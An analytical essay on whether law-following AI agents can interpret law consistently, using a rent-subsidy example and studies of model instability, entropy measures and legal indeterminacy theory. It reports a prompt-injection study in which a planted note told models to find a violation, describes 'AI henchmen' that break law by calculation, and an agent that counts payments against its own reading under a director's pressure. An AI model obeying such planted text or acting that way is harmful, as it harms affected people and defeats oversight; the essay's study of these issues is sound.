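# Unstable legal interpretation as a threat to law-following AI agents

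## AI agents that follow the law, and why they must interpret it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organization, which lawyers and economists call its principal. It sends messages, fills in forms, moves money or writes and runs software, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for a person to read. Much of what people do at a computer can be a crime, a breach of contract or another legal wrong, and an agent with the same tools can do the same harm. Some legal scholars therefore propose that developers build law-following AI agents, which refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, even when the principal insists.

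A law-following AI agent obeys its own reading of the law, that is, its conclusion about what a legal text means and how it applies to given facts. Human officials and judges interpret the law too, and they often disagree. But if an agent's reading changes because someone rewords a question or runs the same question again, the limits on the agent change without any action by a legislature or court. How much this weakens the proposal for law-following agents depends on how often it happens and on what people need law to do for them.

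### The proposal

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025) that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal, but only within the law. They have in mind an agent that "can do anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as an expert could, though they grant that a workable statute would need a looser definition. They give the constitution and the core of the criminal law much higher priority than rules against jaywalking, and they don't ask for perfect obedience to every law. An agent may sometimes take a legal risk, since nobody can always predict how a law will apply. They would place legal duties on the agent itself without giving it the rights of a person.

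Earlier scholars mostly imagined a more modest approach, in which programmers translate a few legal rules into code. The programmers interpret the law once, and the program then applies their test identically every time. O'Keefe and colleagues think this approach is outdated because language models can now work from statutes and court decisions in ordinary prose. An agent built on such a model can in principle follow a whole body of law, including parts its makers never considered, but it must interpret the law afresh in each case.

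The proposal is meant to keep "AI henchmen" out of use. The online version of *Law-Following AI* (2025) describes a henchman as an agent that is loyal to its principal and treats the law purely as a source of risk. It obeys the law when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who never speeds because a traffic stop could expose the cargo, and breaks the law otherwise. A henchman would make a better accomplice than most people because it has no reason to trade testimony for a lighter sentence, and its owner may be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for henchmen, since every legal limit on an agent has some downside for the user, and plenty of ordinary people might not mind an agent that cut a few corners for them.

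Some evidence suggests that agents will not follow the law by default. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests agents against US copyright law and reports that they tend to put the task ahead of the legal limits. An agent that neglects copyright while finishing a job is not quite a henchman, which breaks the law by calculation, but the copyright holder is harmed either way.

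The case is strongest where agents wield government power. A president governs through officials, who sometimes refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list three things that support such refusals in the United States: employment protection for officials who refuse, the chance that a later administration will prosecute those who break the law, and the officials' own moral commitments. An AI system has none of these unless somebody builds in a substitute. The "rule of law" in their title is the principle that those who hold public power must act under public rules that also bind them.

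*Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note and stopping the medicine that protects his sight. The prisoner can sue her for damages under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he would have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under that statute and the state is immune. Since remedies after the event are so weak, O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test agents before deployment, and they suggest that Congress could void the official acts of any agent not shown to be law-following.

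### Why law and not ethics

Developers could instead give agents ethical values that no principal can override. AI researchers call this value alignment, and it raises the problem of whose values to use. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples, though it drew couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google's staff had built their politics into the product.

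O'Keefe and colleagues offer four reasons for turning to law. First, law in a republic has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because elected legislatures make it and independent courts check it. Second, lawyers broadly agree that law is found in constitutions, statutes passed by legislatures, regulations, and precedents (earlier court decisions that later courts follow or at least take into account), while ethics has no comparable list of sources. Third, legal texts are usually clearer than moral maxims. Fourth, institutions exist to settle disagreements about what a law means. More than forty scholars examined the proposal at the first workshop on the subject, held at the University of Cambridge from 6 to 8 August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the same four reasons as legitimacy, authoritativeness,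 precision and resolvability.

A statute keeps its democratic legitimacy and its place among the recognised sources of law even if every agent in the country misreads it. But clear wording is useful only if different readers interpret it the same way and each reader interprets it consistently over time. If agents do neither, a clear statute constrains them hardly more than a vague one. Settling disputes also depends on consistent interpretation. A court can correct a reading only if someone can identify it and complain about it, and the court's ruling guides later conduct only if agents apply it the same way each time. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, where they quote a warning that applying a written law always requires interpretation, so human decision-makers have to stay in the system.

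The proposal's supporters are comparing law with ethics. An agent that interprets text erratically would apply "be just" no more consistently than a housing regulation, and probably less, so instability is a poor reason for going back to ethics. The supporters also don't treat law as a complete guide to conduct. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever systems will be good at finding them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call law a lower bound, but erratic interpretation threatens even that.

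### The sister's money

Suppose a city housing agency subsidises rents so that each tenant pays 30 percent of household income and the agency pays the rest. An AI agent reviews every file once a year. Under the city's regulation, household income includes "regular income from any source, including money from persons outside the household". One tenant's sister sent her money in seven of the last twelve months, in amounts between $40 and $300, for a total of $1,150. If that is regular income, the tenant's rent goes up by about $29 a month. The agency's director, who is over budget, has told the agent to count every deposit it finds. Whether this order from the agent's principal is lawful for this tenant depends on whether the sister's payments count as "regular".

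Real regulations have used similar wording. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) counted "regular contributions or gifts" from people living elsewhere as income for US housing programmes. Nan McKay's *How to Consider Cash and Other Contributions When Calculating Rent* quotes examples from the federal handbook, in which a father's payments of his daughter's monthly utility bills, averaging about $100, count as her income but sporadic gifts do not. The sister's money falls somewhere between the two. Federal drafters have since changed the rule. A housing agency's plan, *HOTMA Chapter 6 B Income and Subsidy (Draft)*, explains that all income now generally counts unless a regulation excludes it. One exclusion, discussed in The Habitat Group's *How to Treat Households Nonrecurring Income Under HOTMA*, is for nonrecurring income, so an official must still decide whether seven payments in twelve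 months are "nonrecurring".

The agent must first find the law that applies to the file. City, state and federal provisions may all be relevant, and the agent needs the version in force on the right date. The jurisdiction is clear in this case because the tenant, dwelling and agency are all in one city, but Kolt and colleagues point out that an agent's servers, developer and user may each be in a different jurisdiction. The amount of law is also a difficulty. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, note that the scholars who propose such agents envisage them reasoning over legal codes with thousands of provisions.

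The agent must then interpret the text it has found. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes its test in advance, while a standard, such as reasonable care, leaves the test to the judgment of whoever applies it. The city could have written a rule, such as payments in at least nine months out of twelve, but "regular" is much more like a standard.

Choosing an interpretive method may not settle the question, because interpreters who share a method can still disagree. Textualists follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and purposivists follow the aim behind them. One textualist will take "regular" to mean "at even intervals", which excludes the sister's payments, while another will take it to mean "habitual", which arguably includes them. A purposivist may ask what income the tenant can rely on when the rent is due, and she cannot rely on a sister who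 skipped five months. But if the aim is to measure what a household can afford, there is a case for counting the whole $1,150, since it helped cover expenses. Participants at the Cambridge workshop asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist but left the question open, so for now designers choose the method.

The agent must then apply its reading to the facts, which also need interpreting, before it can act, refuse or ask. A deposit from a sister may be a gift or the repayment of a loan. The agent can count the money and send the tenant a notice of her new rent, tell the director that it will not count the money, or pass the file to a human lawyer.

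### Why the agent cannot always ask

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refer some doubtful cases to a lawyer, but they reject this as a general practice because an agent that waited for a lawyer at every legal question would lose most of the speed that made it worth having. Even the tenant's file raises several such questions, including whether the agent may look at her bank records, whether it must hear her explanation first, and how much notice she gets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise says that law has to be applied at the time of each act and at the pace at which agents act. Referral also requires interpretation, because to know that a case is doubtful enough for a lawyer, the agent must already have read the law and judged how clear it is. A wrong or wavering reading can therefore also keep the agent from asking for help.

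If the agent has to decide alone, its designers must choose how it should interpret the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider two options. The agent might rely on its own considered judgment of the legal materials, but it could reach eccentric conclusions and unsettle the legal order by acting on them. Or it might predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. Federal judges do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule on a point of state law. The agent's prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing the judge, and prediction gives little help with the many rules on government conduct that never reach a court. The question of the sister's money may well never reach one, since few tenants will litigate over $29 a month.

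Both possibilities require an agent that is good at legal reasoning, and AI models have improved at this quickly. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at best a B in law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. These grades help show whether an agent can interpret the law well, but they are little evidence of whether the same model would give the same answer if asked again, because the examiner usually marks one script.

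It might not, and the reason lies in how a language model produces text. The model computes a score *z* for every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one candidate at random. Then it repeats the process for the following word. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. The probability of candidate *i* is

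$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, it always picks the most likely word. Suppose that, at the decisive word in the tenant's file, the model gives "regular" a probability of 0.6 and "irregular" 0.4. At temperature 1, four runs in ten choose "irregular", the outcome in her favour, and at temperature 0.5, about three in ten still do. In practice, an agent usually writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so a chance difference in an early sentence can change the rest of the argument.

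Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely word, is not always an option. Liao and colleagues explain that it can cause loops or malformed output, and that some commercial models do not offer the setting. They ran their judge models, which are language models that decide whether conduct breaks a rule, at temperature 1. To allow for the randomness, they asked the model every question five times and averaged the results, whereas the tenant's case gets only one run unless the agency pays for more.

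## Unstable interpretation and unclear law

The housing agency runs the tenant's file only once, so nobody there learns whether a second run would have set a different rent. If a second run would have done so, the agent is an unstable interpreter, meaning that its reading changes when nothing legally relevant has changed. "Interpreter" has to mean whatever the agency uses to read the regulation, including a new model that its supplier installs overnight, because the tenant pays the resulting rent whichever version set it.

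A little notation makes the definition exact. Let *R* be the reading, *L* the law in force, *F* the facts of the case, and *C* everything else that reaches the agent or affects its computation, such as the phrasing of the question, the order of the documents and the random draws. The agent is unstable on a case if there are two sets of circumstances, *C*₁ and *C*₂, for which

$$R(L, F, C_1) \neq R(L, F, C_2)$$

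Sorting the details of a case into *F* and *C* still takes legal judgment. The tenant's surname belongs in *C*, and the sister's address belongs in *F* because the regulation mentions persons outside the household. But two lawyers could disagree about where to put a note that the July payment was for a funeral.

### Where the changes come from

*Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, lists temperature, small differences in wording and changes to the underlying model as reasons why the same question can get different answers. Temperature explains only part of this instability. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard legal questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, repeating each question twenty times with identical wording and the temperature set to zero. Each model answered some questions inconsistently,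 naming one party as the winner in some runs and the other party in the rest.

They can't say why, since the models are proprietary, but rounding is one possible cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1000 when added from left to right, but 1001 when the small numbers are added first. A difference that small can change the model's next word only when two candidates are almost tied.

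*Aynaz* (2026), a test of software that explains words and figures in documents, includes an unplanned comparison of this kind. A judge model graded the same 131 answers twice in one day with the same prompt, but the servers moved from two graphics processors to one between the runs. Twenty-four verdicts changed, most of them slightly. Three runs on an unchanged set-up had given identical verdicts on all 120 cases they shared. An agency that tested its agent by repeating questions on one machine could therefore get identical answers every time, then get different ones when the supplier changed its server set-up.

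Rewording a question can also change the answer. The agency might ask whether the sister's money is regular income, or whether the agent agrees that it is not. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reworded questions about ordinary meaning in this way without changing their content, and found both answers from the same model on nearly every scenario. Some of that change may be run-to-run variation, because rewording a question also means asking it again. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often each judge model agrees with itself across phrasings and on exact repeats. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks.

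An agent also reads whatever else is in the file. Suppose a letter among the tenant's papers contains a stray sentence telling the reader to count all family transfers this year. Unless its author had authority to change the rule, the sentence belongs in *C*. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) inserted a fake registry note into the facts of human-rights cases. The note told the model to find a violation whatever the facts. Five models returned that verdict in 73 to 96 percent of cases, but they would have found a violation in some of those cases without the note. The measure of instability is how often the note changed a model's original verdict, which was 19 to 41 percent of the time.

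Argument by an interested party is harder to classify, because a good argument should influence an interpreter. If the director attaches a memo citing an appeal ruling that the agent had overlooked, the agent should reconsider, because the ruling was always part of *L* and the agent is correcting a mistake. If the memo only repeats the director's demand more firmly, an agent that changes its reading is unstable. A memo that makes a respectable case for one side falls between these two. Courts deal with such a case by hearing the other side too, and an agent that agrees with whichever side wrote last is unstable even if each memo was sound.

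The last source of instability is a change of model. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to Korean customer-support dialogues. When a customer had only hinted at the facts that triggered an exception, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43 to 92 percent across models. Most of the models gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so run-to-run variation explains only part of the disagreement between them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a non-legal task. One judge model repeated 92 percent of its verdicts after a change of prompt, while different models agreed with it on 77 to 90 percent. A supplier's upgrade may therefore change how an agent reads the law more than the chance variation that an agency would think to test for.

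### Error, bias, disobedience and new law

An agent can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked Qwen-3.5-9B thirty questions about contracts twelve times each, three times under each of four request set-ups. The model always gave the same answer to identical requests, but one change of set-up flipped its answers to eight of the thirty questions. On four questions it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times, so repeating the questions would not have exposed those mistakes.

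Bias is a lean in one direction, and it may or may not involve instability. An agent that resolves every doubt in the agency's favour is biased but stable. An agent that counts family money more readily when the tenant has a foreign surname is both biased and unstable, because the surname should make no difference. Changing the surname in a tenant's file might reveal this, but running the same file twenty times would not.

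An agent disobeys when it acts against its own reading of the law. Suppose the agent concludes that the sister's payments are not regular income but counts them anyway because the director insisted. Its reading has not changed, but the tenant gets the same notice of higher rent that an agent whose reading did change might have sent her. Only a truthful record of the agent's reasoning would show which had happened.

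An agent must sometimes change its reading of a law. If an appeal court rules that payments in seven months out of twelve are regular, *L* has changed and the agent must follow the ruling. The facts can change too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an odd case in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. When told of a deadly outbreak and a lockdown, the model shut two passengers in the elevator for their safety. When later told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer would do more harm than good. Whether or not the first decision was right, the second responded to a new fact, which does not by itself make the model unstable.

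### Two measures

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure stability by asking the same question many times and calculating the share of runs that give the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favour one party and 6 the other, stability is 70 percent. With two possible answers, the score cannot fall below 50 percent. They call a model unstable on a question if its measured score is below 100 percent. This test is strict but can still miss instability. An agent with a 5 percent chance of giving the minority answer on each run will give the same answer in all 20 runs about 36 percent of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

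Blair-Stanek and Van Durme point out that the score also differs from confidence. It measures stability, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer across runs, while confidence is how certain the model is that one answer is right. An agent may express great certainty in all twenty runs and still give one answer in 14 of them and the opposite answer in 6.

He and colleagues measure disagreement within a panel instead. Their panels are either five different models or one model that they tell to follow each of twelve interpretive strategies, most of which they adapted from the maxims that courts use to read statutes. For a given case, let *P*(*y*) be the share of the panel that reaches verdict *y*. The measure is Shannon entropy, a standard quantity from information theory:

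$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A unanimous panel scores 0, and an even split between two verdicts scores 1. If three of five judges count the sister's money and two do not, the entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4) \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

A 4–1 split still scores 0.72, so a single dissenter moves the measure most of the way to its maximum.

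A 3–2 split on one occasion can have different causes. Each of the five judges may give the same answer every time, with three reading "regular" one way and two the other. Or all five may be identical, each counting the money in six runs out of ten. Pooling many runs from every judge gives an entropy of about 0.97 bits in both cases. One can tell them apart by computing each judge's entropy over its own repeated runs and subtracting the average from the pooled figure. The difference measures disagreement between judges, which is about 0.97 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

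He and colleagues treat a panel's entropy as an approximation of the rule's ambiguity, provided that the interpreters are reasonable. They count an interpreter as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support for its approach and reasons without contradiction. This is a large assumption. It fits the five steady judges fairly well, but if the judges waver at random, their entropy may reflect the models more than the rule. Whether either kind of variation comes from the law itself depends on whether the law had one answer to begin with, which legal philosophers have long debated.

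### How much of the variation belongs to the law

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of unclear law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Kennedy's *A Left Phenomenological Critique of the Hart/Kelsen Theory of Legal Interpretation* sets it out in order to criticise it. On Hart's account, a rule has a core of cases that it plainly covers and a penumbra of doubtful ones. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a car driven across the grass falls in the core, while the usual example of a doubtful case is an ambulance. A judge applies the rule in core cases but has discretion in doubtful ones, and in effect makes a little law when deciding them.

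On Hart's account, an agent whose answers vary in a core case sometimes misapplies the law. In a penumbral case, neither answer breaks a rule, but the agent is exercising discretion that perhaps nobody meant to give it. Kennedy objects that Hart never explains how the interpreter decides which kind of case it is. An agent that refers doubtful cases to a lawyer has to make that decision to know which ones to refer.

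Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, thought the problem extended well beyond a few odd cases. *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (Llewellyn, 1950) lists 28 pairs of opposing canons, the maxims that courts cite when they interpret statutes. Courts accept both canons in each pair. One canon requires a court to give effect to every word, so "regular" must exclude something, and the sister's uneven payments are an obvious candidate. Another gives general terms a general construction, so "any source" should be read broadly and her money counts. Llewellyn supplied a recognised reply to each. He held that a court may have "two, three, or ten" correct answers available.

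Llewellyn estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court sees the sense of the situation so clearly that lining up the authorities is nearly automatic. He also thought that the court's tradition and its judges' temper narrow the choice, so he did not conclude that judges decide at random. If Llewellyn was right, teaching an agent the canons will not make its interpretations stable, because the canons supply arguments for both answers. The agent would also need something like a court's habits. Models do seem to have such habits. A study by He and colleagues found that five models leaned towards broad readings of most of the 56 rules tested, but the strength of the lean differed by model, and most of the models leaned towards narrow readings of a few rules. All 56 rules came from an AI company's published principles for its chatbot and are vaguer than most statutes.

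Critical legal studies, a movement that began in American law schools in the 1970s, took this doubt much further. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, describes its central thesis as the claim that existing doctrine lets a judge justify any result in any case. One of its techniques was to pair each rule with a counterrule, much as Llewellyn had done with canons. In Kennedy's example, an agreement that raises one party's obligations and gives that party nothing in return is unenforceable, unless the judge finds that the parties cancelled the old contract and made a new one on the harsher terms. *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law* describes critical legal scholar Mark Kelman's view that even easy cases prove indeterminate on close inspection. The claim still has defenders. Pi, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, argues that neither examples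 nor verbal formulas can fix what a rule requires, so any regularity in legal decisions must have causes outside the law. For an AI agent, those causes would presumably lie in its training.

Kennedy's position is more careful than the movement's reputation, since he rejects both the idea that all law is indeterminate and the idea that there is always a correct answer. In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication*, Kennedy (1986) imagines himself as a judge whose preferred outcome seems to conflict with the law. Hogan (2015) explains in *The Misplaced Role of Phenomenology in Duncan Kennedy's Theory of Legal Interpretation* that Kennedy expects any theory of interpretation to account for the experience of being free and bound at once. The judge works on the legal materials to change how the case first looked, and the materials resist as wood resists a carpenter. In his later paper, Kennedy concludes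 that a rule is determinate only in the sense that the interpreter tried to shift it and failed. The outcome depends on time, strategy and skill as well as on the rule.

A clerk who wants the sister's money to count has an afternoon to build the argument, while an AI agent can draft a hundred arguments in that time. If Kennedy is right, rules that withstood people's efforts to reinterpret them may constrain an agent less, and perhaps almost any action would be allowed under some reading.

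Solum's reply starts with easy cases. Nobody breaks the law by eating ice cream at home, and his article's opening paragraph does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) sets out the same argument with a man's visit to a California beach and a section of the federal antitrust statute. One such case is enough to refute the claim that the law never settles anything. Solum then separates three conditions, by comparing the results that a judge could square with the legal materials with all the results imaginable:

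- The law is determinate in a case if exactly one result fits the materials.
- It is indeterminate if every imaginable result fits.
- It is underdeterminate if some results fit and others do not, and the law does not narrow them to one.

Solum thinks that even the hardest cases are only underdeterminate. A critic had suggested that the constitutional minimum age of 35 for a US president might stand for maturity, so that a precocious 34-year-old would qualify. Solum answers that even this reading would exclude a very immature child of eleven. In the tenant's file, the agency may be able to defend counting $1,150 or counting nothing, but no lawyer could defend counting $11,500. A test of an agent should therefore record both how often its readings change and whether they stay within the defensible range. Ken Kress, another critic of the movement, argued in 1989 that the law is at most moderately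 indeterminate and that this does not make courts illegitimate. Other philosophers have found the distinction less reassuring than Solum does. If two outcomes fit the law and the parties care which one they get, as the tenant does with $29 a month at stake, something other than law still decides between them.

Solum also discusses a doubt associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein. No rule can fully specify its own application, so a sufficiently perverse reader could insist that a blue Mercedes is not a motor vehicle on Tuesdays. The usual answer is that people apply rules within a shared practice. A signpost carries no instruction to follow its pointed end, but a traveller who follows the blunt end has still misread it. Human readers already know this practice, and a language model has learned much of it from text. Part of the worry about an unstable agent is that it will occasionally depart from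 the practice and give fluent reasons for doing so.

Ronald Dworkin disagreed with the critical scholars. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024), he held that every hard question of law has one correct answer, and his theory of "law as integrity", which treats the law as a coherent body of principle, depends on that claim. In *No right answer*, Dworkin argues more cautiously that questions without a right answer may be much rarer in the American legal system than people suppose. Capps (2025) revives a similar view in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively arguing that vagueness, ambiguity and silence never actually leave judges without law to apply. He admits that most legal scholars disagree. If Dworkin is right, an agent that splits 12 to 8 on the sister's money is wrong in at least eight runs, and the unclear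 wording does not excuse those errors. His view doesn't support the steady agent either, since it could give the same wrong answer every time.

The experiments cannot settle the dispute between these philosophers, but they help show how much of the instability unclear law could explain. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their questions from federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments, which is consistent with the questions falling in the law's penumbra. But if unclear law were the main cause, the same questions should have produced unstable answers from all three models, and mostly they didn't. Only 24 of the 500 questions did so, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between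 the models' stability scores ran from 0.12 to 0.18. Most of the instability was specific to each model. This evidence is limited because every question in the set was hard, and correlations tend to shrink when cases are similar in difficulty, but it still counts against unclear law as the cause of most of the instability.

### Three agents and one housing rule

Suppose another tenant's father, who lives elsewhere, pays her $200 on the first of every month, all year. That is regular income on any sensible meaning of "regular". An agent that counts it in 18 runs out of 20 has a stability score of 90 percent. In the other two runs, it leaves out $2,400 a year and sets her rent $60 a month too low. Hart, Solum and Dworkin could all call those two runs mistakes, and the vagueness of "regular" in borderline cases doesn't excuse them.

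An agent might handle the father's payments correctly in every run but count the sister's money in only 12 runs out of 20. Its score on that file is 60 percent, much lower than 90, but on Hart's view it has not misapplied the law. Somebody must therefore judge how clear each case was before stability scores from different cases can be compared.

Even when two answers are both lawful, chance may not be an acceptable way to choose between them. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recount that a Virginia judge, James Shull, settled a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Kennedy describes something similar in judges who alternate unpredictably between ideological sides to appear neutral, which he regards as bad faith. An agent whose answers vary has at least one advantage over a coin, because running it repeatedly reveals that the case was close.

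An agent that counts the sister's money in all 20 runs gives no such warning. It scores 100 percent for stability, and a panel of five copies scores zero bits, the same results as for the father's payments. But "regular" is still ambiguous, since it can mean either at even intervals or habitual. It is also vague, because someone who settles on "habitual" still has to decide how many months out of twelve make a habit. The agent has made both choices, but its output may not show that there were any to make.

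*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as what happens when a model encounters a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the deliberation and argument by which people would normally settle the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, and a yes-or-no answer from the model hides that. In another, a federal judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". ChatGPT answered that it can and gave a tidy explanation, but didn't mention the competing definitions on which the dispute depended.

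Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement within a panel as noise to remove. They take a split among models over whether a chatbot's reply serves humanity's benefit as a sign that reasonable people would split too. Full agreement might trouble them more, since it would make a contested reading look like the only one. The results on split appeals give some support to this worry. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 sided with the same party about 79 percent of the time, but each matched the actual court in only slightly more than half of its answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the question summaries may have slanted the models one way, or that similar training makes them answer alike. If either explanation is right, agreement among models is poor evidence that the law was clear.

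Somebody has to choose a reading, because the tenant needs one rent. Courts rule out readings every day, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often do the same to be useful. They object to how the choice is made. When a court or a city council settles what "regular" means, an identifiable body decides in the open, by a known procedure, and people can dispute the result. The agent settles the meaning for every file in the city at once, and the director may believe that it only applied the rule.

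An auditor can at least reveal the choice by changing the facts. She can run the sister's file with payments in eleven months, then ten, and so on down to one. A consistent agent will stop counting the money at some point. If it always stops between six months and five, the agency has been applying a six-month rule that the city council never passed.

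## How consistently language models apply legal rules

An auditor who varies the payments in one file learns how one agent interprets one word. Researchers have tested many models on hundreds of legal questions under controlled conditions. The models ranged from contradicting themselves on half the questions to never doing so. Much of this variation comes from how hard the questions were and how old the models were.

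### Hard appeals and a routine lawsuit

The best-known figures come from a test on split federal appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published in January 2025. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each court decision into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. They told o1 to present both sides equally strongly, to avoid hinting at who had won, and to change the names, since the models under test had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6 percent of the 500 questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

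Those percentages are the share of questions that each model answered inconsistently, and a question was included even if only one run in twenty differed from the rest. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions that only just missed perfect consistency. A lawyer who asked GPT-4o the same question twice would therefore have got conflicting answers much less than 43 percent of the time. The rate would be at most about 22 percent, which assumes that every unstable question split ten runs to ten.

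The questions were also hard by design. Appeals judges had divided over every case in the set, so the rates are weak evidence of how consistently models answer easy questions, such as whether a father's monthly $200 is regular income. One question that all three models answered inconsistently concerns commercial free speech, and the answer depends on whether a restriction goes no further than the state's interest requires. Each model found that the restriction met this test in some runs and failed it in others.

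Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 (28 percent, plus or minus 12 points). o1 was probably more stable than GPT-4o, even though o1 runs at a fixed temperature of 1 and GPT-4o ran at zero.

No published study appears to have repeated the 500 questions on models released in 2026. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, put five of the cases to models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested whether a better advocate could sway a model, and found that one could sway every model to some degree. Their test required changing the arguments from run to run, so any estimate of current rates has to come from other tests.

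National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes one of these, which ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were 97 to 100 percent consistent on multiple-choice questions like those in bar exams. When they had to apply legal principles to new facts, consistency ranged from 62 to 92 percent on simpler tasks and from 17 to 61 percent on complex ones. The measure is demanding because two answers count as consistent only if both the outcome and the reasoning match. Two runs that set the tenant's rent at the same figure for different reasons would count as inconsistent, even though the tenant would owe the same amount.

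Newer models do far better on at least one routine question. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman badly hurt in a car accident sues the friend who was driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life are $750,000. The judge must decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which allows the whole sum, or Kansas law, which caps it at $250,000 in the experiment's materials.

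In half of the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

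GPT-5 read the full briefs and legal sources and decided each version 25 times at temperature 1. All 200 decisions matched the answer the experiment treats as correct, as did all of Gemini 3 Pro's. The human judges, who had 50 minutes each, matched it 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 does not seem to have memorized the answers in training, since it could not identify the source of the materials and several times attributed them to the wrong scholar.

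Older and smaller models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expected answer in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 percent, and GPT-4.1 in 50 percent. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that it may default to the law of the parties' shared home, whatever the governing doctrine.

GPT-5's perfect score is strong but narrow evidence, because all eight versions of the case pose the same legal question and supply the relevant sources. Twenty-five matching answers to one version are still compatible with an error rate as high as 11 percent, since 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05. Pooling all 200 runs lowers that limit to about 1.5 percent, if the eight versions are equally easy. In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), which used an appeal from a war-crimes conviction, several newer models responded to how sympathetic the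 defendant was, although precedent nearly always mattered more.

Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has one answer. It tells courts to weigh the place of injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship. One of the human judges applied Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, which is at least arguable. If that judge was within the law, GPT-5 settled an open question the same way in all hundred of its answers to the South Dakota versions, which is ambiguity collapse. The gap between GPT-5 and the human judges would then look smaller than 100 to 52.

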